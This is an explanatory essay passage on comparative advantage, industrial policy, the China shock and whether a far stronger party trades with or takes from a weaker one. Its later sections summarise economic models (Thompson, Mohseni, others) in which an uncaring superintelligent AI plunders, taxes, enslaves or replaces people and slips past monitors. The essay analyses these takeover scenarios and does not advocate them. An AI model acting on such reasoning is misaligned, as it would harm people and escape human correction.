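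One success could be luck, but the economist Nathan Lane studied the whole programme that POSCO belonged to. From 1973 to 1979, South Korea gave cheap credit and other support to heavy industries such as steel, shipbuilding and chemicals. Lane compared these with other Korean manufacturing industries. The supported industries grew faster and became more successful exporters, and the firms that bought their products benefited too. The effects lasted after the government cut back its support following President Park Chung Hee's assassination in 1979. This fits Redding's idea that a temporary subsidy can create a lasting advantage. But Lane compared industries within Korea, so his results don't show whether the country as a whole gained more than the programme cost.

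Chinese shipbuilding shows that a policy can make a country the leader in an industry and still waste money. In the 2000s the Chinese government set out to make the country the world's largest shipbuilder, and it succeeded within a few years. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur estimated that its subsidies came to roughly 550 billion yuan between 2006 and 2013, and that the extra profits of Chinese shipbuilders over their lifetimes were only about 18 per cent of that. Paying new firms to enter was especially wasteful, because it attracted many small, inefficient yards. Some of the remaining money benefited shipping companies around the world through cheaper ships.

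These cases show that policy can create a comparative advantage as well as be guided by one. This can take years when the producers are people. POSCO, for example, needed about 12 years to become one of the cheapest steel producers in the world.

### The China shock

In the models, workers who lose one job immediately find another in an industry where their country has a comparative advantage. Rapid growth in Chinese exports after 1990 let economists see how workers actually adjust.

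David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) divided the United States into 722 local labour markets. They compared changes in employment in places that made goods China was beginning to export in large quantities, such as furniture and toys, with changes in places that made things China did not sell. American imports might also have risen because of changes in American demand, so they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by changes in China.

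Places that competed more with China lost more manufacturing jobs, and more of their residents were out of work or receiving disability payments. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. With Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they later estimated that it eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

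The growth in Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, but in 2021 Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the affected places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. In 2025, they and other colleagues followed individual workers and found that the number of jobs in these places had more than recovered, but mostly because young people and immigrants had taken jobs in services such as healthcare, education and retail. Few of the former factory workers had moved away or taken the new jobs.

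Other economists have found that the country as a whole gained. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) built a model of the American economy in which it is hard for workers to move between jobs and places. In their model, Chinese competition removed about 550,000 manufacturing jobs but raised average welfare by about 0.2 per cent. Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi (2023) also found an average gain, although some groups of workers lost up to about five times as much as the average person gained.

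These findings are compatible with the local studies, because a comparison between places can't detect a benefit they all share equally, such as cheaper toys. The estimated national gain comes from a model and depends on its assumptions. It is also small. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, 0.2 per cent is $100, which would not make up for permanently losing a factory job.

### A producer that improves in months

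AI could go through changes like these much faster than a country. In the table based on Samuelson's example, China has to become 64 times as good at making machines to reach the last row. If its productivity in machines grew 5 per cent a year faster than in clothing, this would take about 85 years. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls ninefold a year. If AI improved at that rate in one kind of work and not in others, it would make the same 64-fold gain in less than two years. This is unlikely, because better models usually improve at many kinds of work at once, which changes relative productivities less.

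People would always have a comparative advantage in something, but after about 15 months it would be in a different kind of work. This matters because changing jobs is expensive. Suppose a training course costs someone $80,000 in fees and lost pay and raises her income by $20,000 a year. She needs four years in the new job to get her money back, so if AI takes over the job after three, she would have been better off not training. She might reasonably decide to stay in worse-paid work she can already do, and the economy would then lose part of the gain that trade with AI could bring.

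The China shock makes this a serious concern. Many workers had not adjusted to one large change after ten or twenty years, so they are unlikely to keep up with a new one every year or two. In some ways the comparison may understate the problem. Chinese factories competed mainly with other factories, and services kept hiring. AI also competes in services, and a developer can offer it everywhere at once. But businesses need time to reorganise their work around AI, and shortages of compute can slow its spread, so jobs may change much more slowly than AI's abilities.

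Redding's reason for avoiding trade applies less well to AI. In his model, trade does long-run harm when an industry moves to a partner that learns more slowly, but AI will probably learn faster than people in most kinds of work. What one copy of an AI learns can improve all the others, while every new doctor has to start from the beginning. People would then gain more from the cheaper goods and services that AI's progress brings than from practising the work themselves.

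But practice also maintains what people could do without AI. Redding assumes that a country never forgets a skill it has stopped using. If people do forget, or if a profession stops training new members, they become less productive in autarky. Trade is still guaranteed to leave them no worse off than autarky would, but this guarantee is worth less each year as autarky gets worse. A town that had relied on AI doctors for 30 years would have few people left who could treat patients if the price went up. It might have good reason to keep some human doctors practising even while AI treated patients for less, much as a country may keep some farms going in case its food imports stop.

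## Whether a much stronger party trades or takes

Ricardo's theorem assumes secure ownership. In his example, Portugal chooses between trading for English cloth and not trading for it, and taking the cloth by force is not an option. A party much stronger than its partner may have that option, and it will trade only if trading is also better for it than taking.

Suppose the stronger party wants goods that are worth $100 to it. If it buys them, it gains $100 minus the price. If it takes them, it gains $100 minus the cost of taking them, which includes the fighting, any punishment, whatever the fighting destroys and the loss of later trade. It therefore prefers to buy when

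price < cost of taking.

The goods are worth the same to the stronger party whether it trades for them or takes them, so their value does not affect the choice. Large gains from trade protect the owner only to the extent that taking the goods would end later trade. Suppose the owner would not sell for less than $40 if she were free to keep the goods.

| Cost of taking the goods | Stronger party's gain from taking them | Lowest price the owner would accept | Highest price the stronger party would pay |
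|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | −$20 | $40 | $100 |
| $70 | $30 | Almost nothing | $70 |
| $20 | $80 | Almost nothing | $20 |

Once the buyer can profit by taking the goods, an owner who refuses an offer loses them anyway, so she will accept almost any price. When taking costs $20, the two sides may still agree on a sale, which both prefer to a fight. But the sale leaves the owner at least $20 worse off than if the buyer had never appeared.

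### Weapons as an economic choice

In his 1993 address *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer complained that economists had studied how people make a living by producing and exchanging goods, but not how they do so by taking what others produce. He contrasted Coase's Theorem, that people never pass up a mutually advantageous exchange, with what he called Machiavelli's Theorem, that nobody ever passes up a chance to gain at someone else's expense. He thought each was only partly true and that people strike a balance between the two.

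Economists usually model a fight with a formula such as

A's chance of winning = A's weapons / (A's weapons + B's weapons).

With 30 weapons against 10, A wins three times out of four. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) uses this kind of formula in a model with two people, one who can produce only fish and the other only corn. Either can make weapons instead, and the winner takes all the food. The table shows a case where each has 100 units of labour and the food is worth fish^0.8 × corn^0.2, so fish matters more.

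| | Secure property | Insecure property |
|---|---|---|
| Labour the fisher spends on weapons | 0 | 43 |
| Labour the farmer spends on weapons | 0 | 66 |
| Total value of the food | 100 | 51 |
| What the fisher gets on average | 80 | 20 |
| What the farmer gets on average | 20 | 31 |

The farmer has a comparative advantage in taking, because spending an hour away from the corn reduces output by less than spending an hour away from the fish. Total output falls by about half, but the farmer ends up with 50% more than under secure property. A party can therefore prefer conflict even when peaceful trade would produce far more.

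By this reasoning, a highly productive AI would have more to lose by fighting than people would. But the formula gives both sides the same chance of winning if they put in the same effort. An AI that was a thousand times better than people at producing and a million times better at fighting would have a comparative advantage in fighting.

Insecure property can also make a country worse off with foreign trade than without it. In another of Skaperdas and Vaidya's models, two groups in one country make butter with their labour and get oil from their land, but some of the land has no secure owner. When the price of oil rises, both groups arm more heavily because this land is worth more. Suppose the country has 100 units each of labour and land, half the land is insecure, and people spend equally on both goods. Without foreign trade, a unit of oil trades for 0.8 units of butter and the groups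 spend a fifth of their labour on weapons. If the country can sell oil abroad for 2 units of butter, they spend half their labour on weapons, and the loss from this extra arming slightly outweighs the gains from trade. Trade leaves the country better off only if the world price of oil is below 0.8 or above about 2.2 units of butter.

None of this makes fighting inevitable. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, found that two sides may cooperate even if they meet only once and no law protects either, though one side may dominate the other while they cooperate.

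### Buying and taking Indian land

The United States both bought land from American Indian nations and took it by force. By the twentieth century it had paid about $800 million for Indian land. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) argue that the country shifted from buying to taking because taking became cheaper relative to buying.

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarises their evidence. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the US government signed far more treaties with Indian nations than it fought battles with them. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. In the early period, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. A standing army let them pass the cost of fighting on to taxpayers. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Indian nations.

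Other things changed along with the army. The American Conservative points out that the frontier had reached the Plains, where nomadic nations that followed the bison found it harder to enforce claims to land. It also dates the rise of the standing army to the years after the Civil War, whereas Reason dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s. Railways and a growing settler population may have mattered too, so a count of treaties and battles can't show how much of the shift was due to the army. But Anderson and McChesney's explanation requires only that taking land became easier for the people who wanted it, not that Indian nations lost any comparative advantage.

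The treaties were often far from free exchange. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992), a thesis on their terms, concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. This is like the sale in the earlier table when taking costs only $20. The government also expelled the Cherokee under an 1835 treaty that a small faction had signed without the Cherokee government's authority.

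### Thompson's case for restraint

The economist Henry Thompson (2026) thinks that even a hostile and extremely powerful AI might hold back from taking everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, he imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. He then weakens people's position step by step.

| People's position | What restrains the AI | What the AI does |
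|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | The penalty costs more than buying | Buys the zinc |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory | It would lose income when they left | Takes only part of the zinc |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | They would produce less in future | Taxes them |
| The AI has only one chance to take from them | They produce no surplus unless it pays first | Pays in advance |

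Punishment works only if people would really carry it out, so theft has to hurt them more than punishing it would. When they can't punish the AI, the outcome depends on how much it values the future. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year if people have fled or cut production, and T what it gets each year if it takes only part. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next year. The AI shows restraint when

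δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, δ must be at least two thirds. The same condition applies whether people can move to a rival or must stay and pay a tax. The AI doesn't trade with people in either case, because it always gains more by taking part of their output than by buying it.

The case of payment in advance draws on Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. If people mine only what they need for themselves, theft brings the AI almost nothing, and it must choose between paying them for future zinc and ignoring them. If trade is worth 50 to it and ignoring people is worth 40, it will pay in advance as long as it values goods delivered later at least 80 per cent as much as goods delivered now. This assumes that people can refuse to work. Thompson accepts that a dominant AI might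 enslave them, and argues that a patient one would then give them food, healthcare and education as long as this raised their output.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that designing AI to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed to stop it from seeking power, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

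### When patience makes things worse

Patience may not always protect the weaker side. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) argue that a party that cares more about the future may be more willing to fight, because winning a war can improve its position for good, while a series of short-term settlements does not.

Thompson's AI can take people's zinc, but it can't take over the mine and run it with machines. Suppose it could do this for a one-off cost of 300 and then earn 60 a year, starting immediately. The table adds this option to the earlier example and gives the present value of each choice.

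| Value today of a unit received next year | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 110 | 80 | −180 | Take everything |
| 0.80 | 140 | 200 | 0 | Tax people |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 900 | Replace people |

A moderately patient AI taxes people, but a very patient one replaces them because it will pay a large cost now for a higher income later. If machines earned less than 40 a year from the mine, the AI would never gain by replacing people, however patient it was.

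Thompson assumes that people's output will remain worth having. In a footnote he justifies this by comparative advantage, arguing as Smith does that the AI's computing power would be worth more elsewhere. The argument holds only while computing power stays scarce, and only if the AI gets more from the mine by leaving people there than by running it without them.

### Mohseni's case against relying on exchange

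In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when a deal with AI leaves people better off than they were before AI existed. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. AI also makes resources more productive for people, so if each unit becomes five times as productive, they need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before.

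An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep its own output up or to avoid harm. The largest share it will give them is

1 − θ + γ.

Here θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and γ is the loss people could impose on it if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of the same output. Suppose people need 20 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before AI.

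| Output the AI could produce without people | Largest share it gives if people can't harm it | Largest share it gives if they can cost it a tenth of its output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 85% | 15% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |

These are upper limits, and people may get much less. An AI with strong bargaining power gives people only the resources needed to keep them and their institutions working, unless people could do better by refusing to deal. Suppose this takes 10 per cent of the resources, and people would lose half of their pre-AI well-being if talks failed. A sufficiently strong AI could then leave them at about 62 per cent of their pre-AI well-being, by Mohseni's formula. People would accept, because refusing would leave them at 50 per cent.

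Mohseni agrees with Smith that comparative advantage means people add something to what AI produces. But what they add must be worth more than the share of resources they need, and they must be able to charge for it. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until none gets more than it would have without a deal.

Once people can neither help nor harm the AI enough to affect its choices, how they fare depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni finds that if the AI always wants more resources, the weight it has to give to human well-being approaches 100 per cent as its abilities grow. If its goals have a limit, a much smaller weight may be enough.

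Competition between AI systems could also weaken this protection. Thompson expects people to benefit when they can move between AIs. Mohseni accepts that competition for human help may raise people's share, but points out that AI systems which keep more for themselves may also grow faster. Suppose a caring AI leaves people 20 per cent of its resources, while monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and confiscate 30 per cent of those AIs' resources. An uncaring AI loses 15 per cent on average, less than the 20 per cent a caring one gives up, so it grows faster.

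### Where Thompson and Mohseni differ

Thompson asks whether people escape total plunder, while Mohseni asks whether they are better off than before AI. An AI that taxed people heavily forever could meet Thompson's standard but fail Mohseni's.

Thompson and Mohseni also disagree about whether AI will go on needing people. Thompson assumes that a dominant AI will still want what people produce. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less and they will be less able to impose costs on it, though he accepts that this need not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. A patient AI has a lasting reason to keep people productive if Thompson is right, but eventually loses that reason if Mohseni is.

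Neither model can show whether a much stronger party would trade or take, because the answer is an assumption in each. But comparative advantage alone does not support Thompson's assumption, because an AI may still get more from people's land and energy by using them itself, like the AI owners who could outbid the teacher for her acre.

### Rights for AI, and AI that needs nothing

In 2026 the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that they and people could trade repeatedly to their mutual benefit. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so courts might fine it for breaking a contract or make it forfeit a deposit, two of the punishments Thompson has in mind.

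Salib and Goldstein make an exception for the most capable systems, which, in a passage Mohseni quotes, they say "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by harming them. Mohseni argues that legal rights support trade only while future trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement. If an AI could gain $50 by breaking a contract and earns $10 a year by keeping it, it takes five years of trade to make up the $50. If the AI can do nearly everything for itself and earns only $1 a year from trade, it takes 50 years. A law that still restrained such an AI would protect people, but someone would have to enforce it. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

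Barnett, who forecast for Epoch AI that wages would fall, took a more hopeful view in 2024. By Mohseni's account, he argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, and that one with limited goals could meet people's material needs using few resources. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had before AI if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking any of it. For people who care only about what they consume, he also accepts Barnett's point about limited goals. People who also want to be able to correct the AI would still need it to care about them enough to accept correction.

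Barnett's point is strongest where the AI would otherwise want to control people for their labour, and weaker where it wants something else they have. A mining company that has automated its mine has no reason to force nearby villagers to work there, but it may still want the ore under their houses.
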